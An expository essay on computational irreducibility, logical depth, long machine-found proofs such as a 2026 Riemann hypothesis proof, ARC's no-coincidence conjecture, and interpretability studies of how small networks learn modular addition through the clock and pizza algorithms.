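The left side of the Rule 30 pattern is fairly regular, but the centre column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and so on) looks random. Stephen Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the column's first billion cells contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros and don't settle into a repeating cycle. He offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Applying the rule directly takes about 500,000 cell updates to find the thousandth cell, and the number grows with the square of n.

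Rule 150, which adds up the three cells and gives 1 if the total is odd, has a shortcut. Counting the starting row as row 1, the cell next to the centre in any row is 1 if the row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and 0 otherwise. One million ends in six zeros in binary, so the cell in the millionth row is 0, and we can find this without computing any earlier rows. In algebraic form, Rule 30 differs from Rule 150 only by an added term, the product of the cell and its right-hand neighbour, and with that term the shortcut no longer works.

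Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it. The rule for such a process is short and complete, and it explains every step. But the only explanation it provides for the value of the thousandth cell is the full sequence of half a million updates that produces it.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column are very simple by this measure. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that includes time. The logical depth of an object is the shortest running time among the programs that produce it and are at most a few bits longer than the shortest such program. A million copies of "01" are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. A record of a million coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the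 record and prints it. An object is deep only if it has a short description and every short description takes a long time to run. Rule 30's centre column is therefore deep if there is no shortcut for computing it.

A longer description can save computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives the example of chess endgame tables, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left. The rules of chess already determine these results, but working them out takes an enormous search. Once the table is stored, a program can look up the answer. Sunehag also mentions a neural network that was trained on the values a chess engine's search gave to moves and plays strongly without searching. Like the table, a trained network can quickly give answers that originally took a great deal of computation, and neither has to contain any reason for them.

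### What has a proof and what does not

Irreducibility is a conjecture for almost every particular system, including Rule 30. A proof would have to rule out every possible faster program, including those that use mathematics nobody has thought of. Wolfram points out that the lower limits on running time that mathematicians can prove are mostly very weak, and are often just the time a program needs to read the digits of n.

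Steps that seem necessary in a long computation may turn out to be avoidable. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit of π meant computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to compute the nth binary digit without the earlier ones, although the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

Recent results on Rule 30 are partial. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column cannot eventually become all zeros or all ones, which excludes the simplest way it could start to repeat. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives formulas that find a cell quickly, but only after someone has constructed the right description of its diagonal. These descriptions grow from 105 terms at index 20 to 64,939 at index 44. The paper does not prove a lower limit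 on the work needed to find a centre cell.

Rule 110 is the usual example of a proven case. It is universal: with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation a computer can. Some of its runs must therefore be as hard to predict as any program. But as Wolfram notes, universality establishes only that such starting rows exist. It doesn't determine how much work a particular row requires.

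### Predicting the large scale

Even if nobody can predict each cell of a cellular automaton, its coarser behaviour may be predictable. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and looked for a rule that the blocks follow.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all its cells were 1. Three steps of Rule 146 on the cells then correspond exactly to one step of Rule 128 on the blocks. Rule 128 is trivial because a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

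Rule 146 gives a 1 for the combinations 111, 100 and 001 and a 0 for everything else. Checking the possible overlaps shows that three ones in a row can come only from five ones in a row one step earlier. Those five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine. So a solid run of ones loses a cell at each end at every step, regardless of the random-looking cells around it. This general rule describes only one aspect of the pattern.

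Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules and concluded that irreducible systems can be predictable on a large scale. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than one would expect from 240 successes. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. For Rule 110, their predictable version marks blocks that read 01010, which Rule 110 never produces, so it predicts only that no such blocks will appear. They showed that a better example is possible in principle, but they built it by running Rule 110 and Rule 128 side by side and then ignoring the output of Rule 110.

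Rule 30 is one of sixteen cellular automaton rules that earlier researchers could not simplify at all. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a much faster method to search every block size up to seven, and they could not simplify any of the sixteen either. Larger blocks might still work.

### Wolfram's argument about machine learning

*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) applies these ideas to trained models. It replaces the neural network with a grid in which each position follows one of two simple rules, such as Rule 4 or Rule 146. Training repeatedly switches the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. This method found a grid whose pattern survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. It also found one that computes a simple mathematical function, which took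 50,000 attempted changes. Runs with different random changes gave completely different grids.

Most of the successful grids look like a mess, and no part has an identifiable function. Wolfram concludes that training searches through the vast variety of things simple programs do and picks out something that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. On this view, we can trace every step of a trained network but should not expect a general account of why it works, except in occasional "pockets" where the computation simplifies.

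The experiments show that training can find a complicated solution when a simple one exists. For the 50-step task, Wolfram could construct a simple solution by hand, placing the second rule at one well-chosen position, but random changes usually missed it. In this case, an explanation is unavailable because the trained system does not use the short rule, not because of irreducibility.

The claim that the messy grids are irreducible has much less support. It rests mostly on how the grids look, and Rule 146 also looks random until one notices what happens to the solid runs. Wolfram could be right about many networks, but showing this would take a serious attempt to find structure in each one.

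### One pass through a network

Irreducibility is also hard to apply to a single prediction, because it concerns how the work grows as a process runs for longer. An image classifier passes every photograph through the same fixed number of layers and does the same amount of arithmetic each time. A network with 7 billion weights that uses each weight once does about 14 billion multiplications and additions, which modern hardware finishes in a fraction of a second. People therefore don't need a shortcut to find out the network's answer, but they still lack a reason for it. A quick computation can fail to provide a reason just as easily as a slow one can.

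The fixed size also limits what a network can do. If Wolfram is right that finding the nth cell in Rule 30's centre column takes work at least proportional to n, then no fixed network can compute the cell for every n, because for large enough n one pass does too little arithmetic. Wolfram tried to train a network to predict the column, without success. He thinks that machine learning will generally fail at tasks that require one specific irreducible computation, and that it does well on "human-like" tasks because many different programs give roughly the right answer. If so, some of those programs may be simple.

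Irreducibility is more relevant where the steps form a long chain. In training, each of perhaps millions of updates starts from the weights left by the previous one. A language model writing a long argument also works through a long chain of steps, since it produces one word or part of a word per pass and then takes its own text as input for the next. The number of dependent steps is then no longer fixed, and it may be impossible to know the conclusion without letting the model write the whole text.

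### The four-colour theorem

Since 1976, mathematicians have had to deal with long computations that establish a result without seeming to explain it. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour.

The proof of the easier five-colour theorem shows, by comparison, why the proof of the four-colour theorem used a computer. Suppose some maps need more than five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Euler's formula implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, so five colours are enough for the rest. If the neighbours use four colours or fewer, a colour is left over for the missing country. If they use all five, swapping two colours along a chain of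 countries can always free one. Five colours are therefore enough for the original map too, so no map needs more than five.

With four colours, the swapping argument fails for a country with five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced the single country with a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer checked that a colouring of a smaller map could always be extended to the whole map. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut the list to 633 in the 1990s, and a computer has since checked the whole proof in a formal language.

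The overall argument is a general rule that explains how a finite number of checks can cover infinitely many maps, but it doesn't explain why every arrangement on the list passes. The 633 checks are like the sixteen divisions by 37, except that nobody has found a proof like Nummela's to explain why they all succeed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a newer and much larger example. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, except for some well-understood ones. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model,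 Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and, according to IANS (2026), nearly 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No paper explained the argument. The next day, Lean's developers and the maintainers of its mathematical library said they were fully confident that the proof was correct.

We may learn little about the theorem from the length of this proof. Alpöge first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but admitted a few days later that he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge as saying, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

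De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians have valued proofs because other people can follow them, share their ideas and check them without having to trust anybody. A formal proof can be correct without offering any of this, and they deny that it is then a proof in the full sense. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "proof", since the computer check leaves no real doubt that the theorem is true. Their complaint about understanding doesn't depend on that word, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation.

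This case differs from the four-colour theorem because the zeta function has infinitely many zeros, which no computer can check one by one. The Lean code must therefore contain an argument that covers all of them. That argument may be ugly and treat different cases in unrelated ways, but it may also contain a good reason that nobody has extracted yet.

Mathematicians can sometimes extract useful ideas quickly from a proof that took a long computation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that the main purpose of solving such problems is to develop understanding, and that a solution from a closed system with enormous computing power would add almost nothing to mathematics. Sunehag's more specific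 test is whether a proof gives its readers ideas that save them work on related problems, regardless of how much computation produced it. Researchers used OpenAI's theorem to prove a further result the day after its release, and others soon wrote a more accessible account of part of the construction.

On the day Alpöge released his proof, a 940-page human-written draft of a proof also appeared. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford University, had worked on it for twelve years. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) describes the central idea. Masullo measures distances between functions so coarsely that only zeros in a band around the line show up in a certain formula, then shrinks the band until only the line is left. Masullo calls the hypothesis a topological phenomenon. His draft proposes the kind of reason people want, which is not evident in Alpöge's proof, though that proof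 is certain. But as of November 2026, mathematicians had raised problems with Masullo's draft, and IANS reported that it couldn't be accepted until these were resolved.

### Facts that are true for no reason

Perhaps some mathematical facts are true for no reason. Gregory Chaitin, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, has argued for this since the 1970s using a number he called Ω. Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. Ω is the probability that the program eventually stops. Each program of k bits that stops adds 2^−k to Ω.

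Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could find out which programs of up to n bits ever stop. They could run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that have stopped, until the total reaches the known digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will run forever, because stopping would add at least 2^−n and push the total above Ω. They could then collect the outputs of the programs of up to n bits that stop and construct an object that none of them produces, which therefore has a complexity of more than n bits. So a program much shorter than n bits can't produce the first n digits of Ω, because it could then be used to construct this object too.

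A set of axioms that takes k bits to write down can determine at most k binary digits of Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, plus a constant. Proving more digits requires adding as much information to the axioms as those digits contain. Chaitin concludes that the digits have their values for no reason simpler than the digits themselves. They are harder to find than the cells of Rule 30, because running that rule long enough always gives the value of any cell.

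The argument is correct, but its implications for the theorems people care about are less clear. Chaitin suggested that mathematicians should sometimes adopt well-supported statements as new axioms, as physicists do, and named the Riemann hypothesis as a candidate. The 2026 proof, which according to APPSO relies only on three standard axioms, shows that this wasn't necessary. The digits of Ω look exactly like coin flips, and on Lange's account a result with nothing striking about it has nothing to explain. Chaitin's examples are therefore true for no reason, but they aren't unexplained coincidences.

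### The no-coincidence principle

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) discusses this idea for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the safety of advanced AI. Its first example is the digits of π. Nobody has proved that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of the total in the long run, but if 3 turned out to make up 11%, any mathematician would expect an explanation.

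The word "outrageous" matters, because ordinary coincidences are bound to happen. Jacob Hilton, also at ARC, points out that about a thousand statements take ten bits to specify, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect around ten of them to be true by luck. Luck may be the only explanation for the repeated 1828 in the digits of e.

Neyman's post states the principle as an exact conjecture about reversible circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns one string of bits into another. It is reversible if every gate is, so that different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits in the conjecture take and return 3n bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

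For n = 20, 2^40 inputs (about 1.1 trillion) end in twenty zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs completely at random, each of these would have about one chance in a million of giving an output that also ends in twenty zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. The probability of finding none is roughly e^(−2^n), or about 1 in 10^455,000.

Neyman defines a random circuit as n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three randomly assigned wires and is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible gates of that size. For n = 20, there are at most about 10^70,000 such circuits, and we would not expect any of them to have P by chance. But a circuit that flips every bit does have P, because an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones.

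The conjecture is that there is a checking program V with the following properties:

- V takes a circuit and a piece of text, called the advice, and accepts or rejects them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of its input.
- For every circuit with P, there is some advice that makes V accept, and its length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

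The advice serves as the explanation. It doesn't have to be a proof, because V may accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. The expected number of cases then falls from 2^n to 1, and the chance of P rises to about 37%. Pointing out the unchanged bits is enough to show that P would not be very surprising, so V should accept this circuit whether or not it has P. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open statement that most computer scientists believe is false.

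An earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that output 1 on every input, was too easy because a program could test for this property fairly well by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. Sampling doesn't work for P, since even in a typical circuit only one in 2^n of the relevant inputs violates it.

### Refuting the conjecture

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every fast checking program V fails, either because it misses some circuit with P or because it accepts too many random ones. One puzzling circuit wouldn't be enough, since V could have that circuit on a built-in list. It would also be hard to know that the circuit had P without finding a reason why. Neyman points out that a refutation could avoid this difficulty by proving that each V misses some circuit, without saying which. Hilton adds that ARC would have to give up the conjecture if circuits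 with P turned out to be common, because P would then not be a coincidence.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with P had a structure that made it obvious why they had P. But one would expect the reason to be easy to see in small circuits. The conjecture may be unprovable even if it is true. ARC doubts that the usual axioms can rule out a circuit that has P by chance.

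### What it would mean for neural networks

A trained network has the surprising property that its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC wants to explain this property from the network's structure, and its researchers say their confidence in such explanations rests partly on the no-coincidence principle. If the conjecture turned out to be false, they might lose that confidence and change direction.

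This seems to contradict Wolfram, who thinks that trained networks just happen to work. I think the two views conflict less over the training examples, where selection explains a lot. Training keeps changing the weights until the network fits those examples, so a good fit is no coincidence, even if the network has no structure worth describing. But training doesn't select for success on photographs outside the training set. A classifier that guessed at random would have less than one chance in 10^150 of getting 900 out of 1,000 new yes-or-no questions right. Something about the network must therefore match something about the world, and saying that the network happens to work doesn't explain the match.

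Even if the conjecture is true, it provides much less than people usually want from an explanation. For n = 20, a random circuit has 8,000 gates and takes about 230,000 bits to write down, and ARC guesses that the advice could be roughly as long as the circuit. That is far shorter than a table of a trillion inputs, but it is nothing like a rule that a person could read. Neyman says that ARC wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a network will do something dangerous, rather than ones that humans can understand. The conjecture also covers only one all-or-nothing property of one kind of circuit, so even a proof would not show that any real network has such an explanation.

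ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025, when the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* noted that nobody at ARC had worked on it directly for some time. A follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, showed that under one further assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. ARC has moved on to a more practical goal, which *Competing with sampling* sets out and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* develops. It wants methods that use a network's weights to estimate how often the network gives a certain output, at least as accurately as the standard method of running it on many random inputs and counting. For an output that occurs once in a billion inputs, counting takes billions of runs, and a better method would have to use something about how the network produces that output.

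## A general rule found inside small networks: modular addition

Researchers can most easily find out whether a trained network uses a general rule when the task is known to have one. The task they have studied most closely is modular addition. To add two numbers modulo n, one adds them and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Hours on a clock face add modulo 12. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 11 + 3 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12.

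### A late jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it had only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. A transformer first replaces each input symbol with a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention step then combines information from the different symbols. The result passes through an ordinary layer of neurons, which compute weighted sums. Finally, the output weights give a score to each of the 113 possible answers.

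The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late jumps grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported them in 2022.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network finds an answer:

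1. The embedding turns each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a dial with 113 marks. At frequency 1, going from one number to the next moves the hand by one mark. At frequency 14 it moves the hand by 14 marks. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which say how far across and how far up the tip of the hand is.
2. The attention step and the neurons combine the cosines and sines of the two angles into the cosine and sine of their sum. This uses identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
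3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. It is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.
4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

A clock hand that has gone round once and a bit further points to the same place as one that has gone only the bit further. The hand therefore points to the remainder without any step that divides by 113 or checks whether the sum is too large.

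We can work through 5 + 4 modulo 7, where there are three different frequencies. (Frequency 4 gives the same cosines as 3, because four marks forward is three marks back.) The scores for the seven candidate answers are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
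| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours on the dial, 1 and 3, each score 0.62. The other frequencies put different numbers next to 2, so different wrong answers come second. Each wrong answer scores well at one frequency and badly at the other two. When the scores from all three frequencies are added, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5.

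Combining frequencies matters much more modulo 113, where the runner-up at any single frequency scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 2.6.

The network uses a general rule that covers all 12,769 sums, including those not in the training set. This rule differs from the one people learn at school, which is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The school rule explains why the network's answers are right, but not how the network computes them.

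### Evidence from the weights

The evidence for this account comes from a Fourier transform, which splits any list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A list of arbitrary numbers would contain some of every frequency. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The output weights consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

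Researchers measure how well a formula fits a network by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the network's scores that the formula reproduces. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 explained 95% of this variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula's values, the loss on the test pairs went down.

A good fit could still be a side effect of some other computation, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores had been slightly harmful. Removing the ten waves from what the output weights receive raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

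Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, report how such changes affect accuracy in networks that add modulo 31, where there are 15 frequencies. With only the eight strongest frequencies left in the input weights, a network got 97% of the test pairs right, compared with 58% when the eight were chosen at random. Removing the eight strongest reduced accuracy to 6%, not far above the 3% from guessing, while removing eight at random reduced it to 44%.

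### Why the jump comes late

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they could also follow its development during training. They measured how well each earlier version of the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The trigonometric procedure gradually formed between then and about pass 9,400, although accuracy on the test pairs hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped after that, while the memorised answers were disappearing from the weights. Those answers had presumably been disturbing the scores for pairs outside the training set.

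The cause seems to be weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once all the training answers are right, weight decay favours the solution with the smallest weights, and a single procedure for all sums needs smaller weights than thousands of stored answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never learned to answer sums they had not been trained on.

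*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, reports that Vikrant Varma and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by using it to predict two new effects and then finding both. In "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising if training continues on a much smaller set of examples, because a few stored answers need smaller weights than the general procedure. "Semi-grokking" is a late jump to only partial accuracy. These successful predictions are good evidence that the idea is more than a redescription of the training curves.

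### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the procedure above the clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different one, which they called the pizza algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and changed the attention step in some of them so that it always gave every symbol equal weight. This change makes it difficult to multiply cosines together, as the clock algorithm requires, and the changed networks used the pizza algorithm.

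The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints between 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all lie on the straight line from 2 to 8, and each pair adds up to 4 modulo 12. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, and the algorithm gets the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, as if the dial were cut into slices.

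The direction of the midpoint is half the sum of the two angles, so the network has to double that angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always close to cos 2t. Neurons that replace negative sums with zero can compute absolute values in pairs. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and their outputs add up to |x|.

This procedure has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. On the clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The pizza score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between the two numbers on the dial. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 give 2. At frequency 1, the clock algorithm gives this answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are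 almost opposite each other. Other frequencies make up for this, since they put 3 and 6 closer together.

The networks behaved as the two formulas predict. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to a single dial, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got no right answers for certain differences between the inputs. With three dials, its accuracy was 91%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three dials. On each single dial, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

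So even for this simple task, we can't tell which rule a network uses just by knowing that it is always right. The rule depended on details of the network's design. Strengthening the attention step switched networks from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only at a higher attention strength. Many networks used neither rule. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

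### One algorithm or several

The clock and the pizza may be two versions of the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare both with the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for splitting a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and because 91 is 7 × 13, only one number is in both sets.

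A prime such as 113 can't be split this way, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate sets. At a given frequency, each neuron is active for a group of answers that lie close together on the dial. Another frequency arranges the numbers differently, so its groups overlap only partly with the first ones. With enough frequencies, only the right answer belongs to all the active groups. On this view, the clock and pizza methods are different implementations of the same procedure.

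This account is general but testable. It predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus should add only a roughly constant number of them. McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention. They also found that networks adding modulo 66, which is not prime, prefer frequencies that divide 66 and so give exact sets. They can't explain why some one-layer networks use every available frequency, or why adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful.

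In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the clock networks, the inputs to the first set of neurons had the same disc shape as in the pizza networks. The researchers make the stronger claim that the pure clock doesn't occur in practice and that the earlier tests don't always separate the two types.

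I think this goes too far. The inputs to the neurons do look nearly identical, but the follow-up's own results show that the two types still differ strongly on one of the earlier tests, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in the first number and in the second. The general account is right about what the networks share, but the distinction between clock and pizza is still needed to explain why one network has trouble with numbers that lie opposite each other and another doesn't.

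Networks can also learn the same rule but spread it over different numbers of neurons, depending partly on the training method. Sager and colleagues changed only how strongly each neuron's weights responded to errors during training. The networks still added by using angles, but the computation occupied the equivalent of about 254 of the 256 neurons in the first layer instead of 154.

### A majority vote

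A complete explanation should also cover how the neurons together produce the right answer and why training produces such neurons. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain both for plain networks with one set of neurons. They studied a network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. After training, each neuron's weights formed waves of a single frequency. The starting point of the waves, called the phase, differed from neuron to neuron.

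A single neuron doesn't reliably indicate the answer. Its contribution to a candidate's score contains a useful term, the cosine for a + b − c, and two unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase. When many neurons share a frequency and have evenly spread phases, the unwanted terms cancel and the useful ones, which don't depend on phase, add up. He and colleagues call this majority voting. The sums for different frequencies then combine as in the table for 5 + 4.

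The vote is slightly flawed because, like the pizza algorithm, these networks do worse when the inputs are far apart on the dial, and the effect doesn't cancel completely. As a result, the answers equal to twice either input score higher than the other wrong answers. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 1.25, while 3 (5 + 5) and 1 (4 + 4) each score 0.375 and all other answers score −0.5. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights make the network's output more certain.

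These scores come from a version of the network whose neurons square their summed inputs, which makes the mathematics easier. To justify the change, He and colleagues took a network trained with ordinary neurons and then replaced the function its neurons apply. The network still got every sum right with squares or absolute values, but with cubes, which keep the sign of the input, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing.

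He and colleagues also explain where each neuron's frequency comes from. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and all of these frequencies grow during training. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its phase in the output weights is close to twice its phase in the input weights. The fastest-growing frequency increases its lead until it dominates the neuron. They proved this for the squaring version with small starting weights. For this one task, this explains why training produced this network and not another, down to the frequency of a single neuron.

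### Two explanations that fit equally well

Sager and colleagues found that explained variance alone is not enough to distinguish the clock from the pizza. When they fitted the clock formula to artificial scores generated from the pizza formula, it explained 81% of the variation. The pizza formula also explained 81% of the variation in artificial clock scores.

This number follows from the factor |cos(θ/2)|, which is the only difference between the formulas. Over all pairs of inputs, the factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2. Either formula therefore explains (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π², or 81%, of the variation in the other. This share is nearly the same for every frequency and every modulus that isn't very small. A researcher who tried only the clock formula could get a fit of 81% on a network that used only the pizza formula. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is too high for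 such a network.

Two other tests do separate the formulas. One adds the pizza formula to the clock formula and checks whether the fit improves. The explained variance rises by 0.19 for artificial pizza scores, but it never rose by more than 0.0012 for the trained networks of Sager and colleagues. The other test, which Zhong and colleagues introduced, measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Sager and colleagues' networks all scored above 0.97, so they weren't pizza networks. This fits the results of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who also found no disc in networks that, like these, receive the two numbers in separate places.

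Even with the pizza algorithm ruled out, the clock formula only partly accounts for the network's scores. In Sager and colleagues' standard network, it explained only 57% of the variation in the scores, although the formula alone gave the right answer for every test pair. Most of the remaining variation differed between networks with different starting weights, which suggests that it isn't a second rule they share.

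In very small networks, several explanations can pass even stricter tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "at least one but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They searched all the parts of a network and found many different circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. They also tested two candidate algorithms by replacing internal values with the ones a different input would have produced. Both algorithms predicted the effect every time, and each matched several different groups of neurons.

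XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where an explanation could be wrong. Modular addition has thousands of inputs and many scores for each, so a better choice of test could distinguish the clock from the pizza. But bigger networks also contain far more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour or helps to change it.

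### A favourable task

Modular addition suits this kind of research unusually well. It follows an exact rule that mathematicians knew long before anyone trained a network. It has so few inputs that researchers can check an explanation on every one. The network is also tiny, and researchers have proved results about the accuracy of similar networks. Even so, the original analysis took a great deal of manual work.

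The Fourier transform also happens to suit modular addition, because numbers on a dial naturally form waves, which the transform finds. For multiplication modulo a prime, earlier researchers had reported that networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found that there was a pattern, which they had missed because they listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. If we label each number by its exponent, multiplying the numbers means adding the labels modulo 6. For 5 × 4, the labels are 5 and 4, which add up to 3, and the third power of 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the network used only a few frequencies, as in addition. Someone who didn't know about these labels would have concluded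 that the network had no simple rule.

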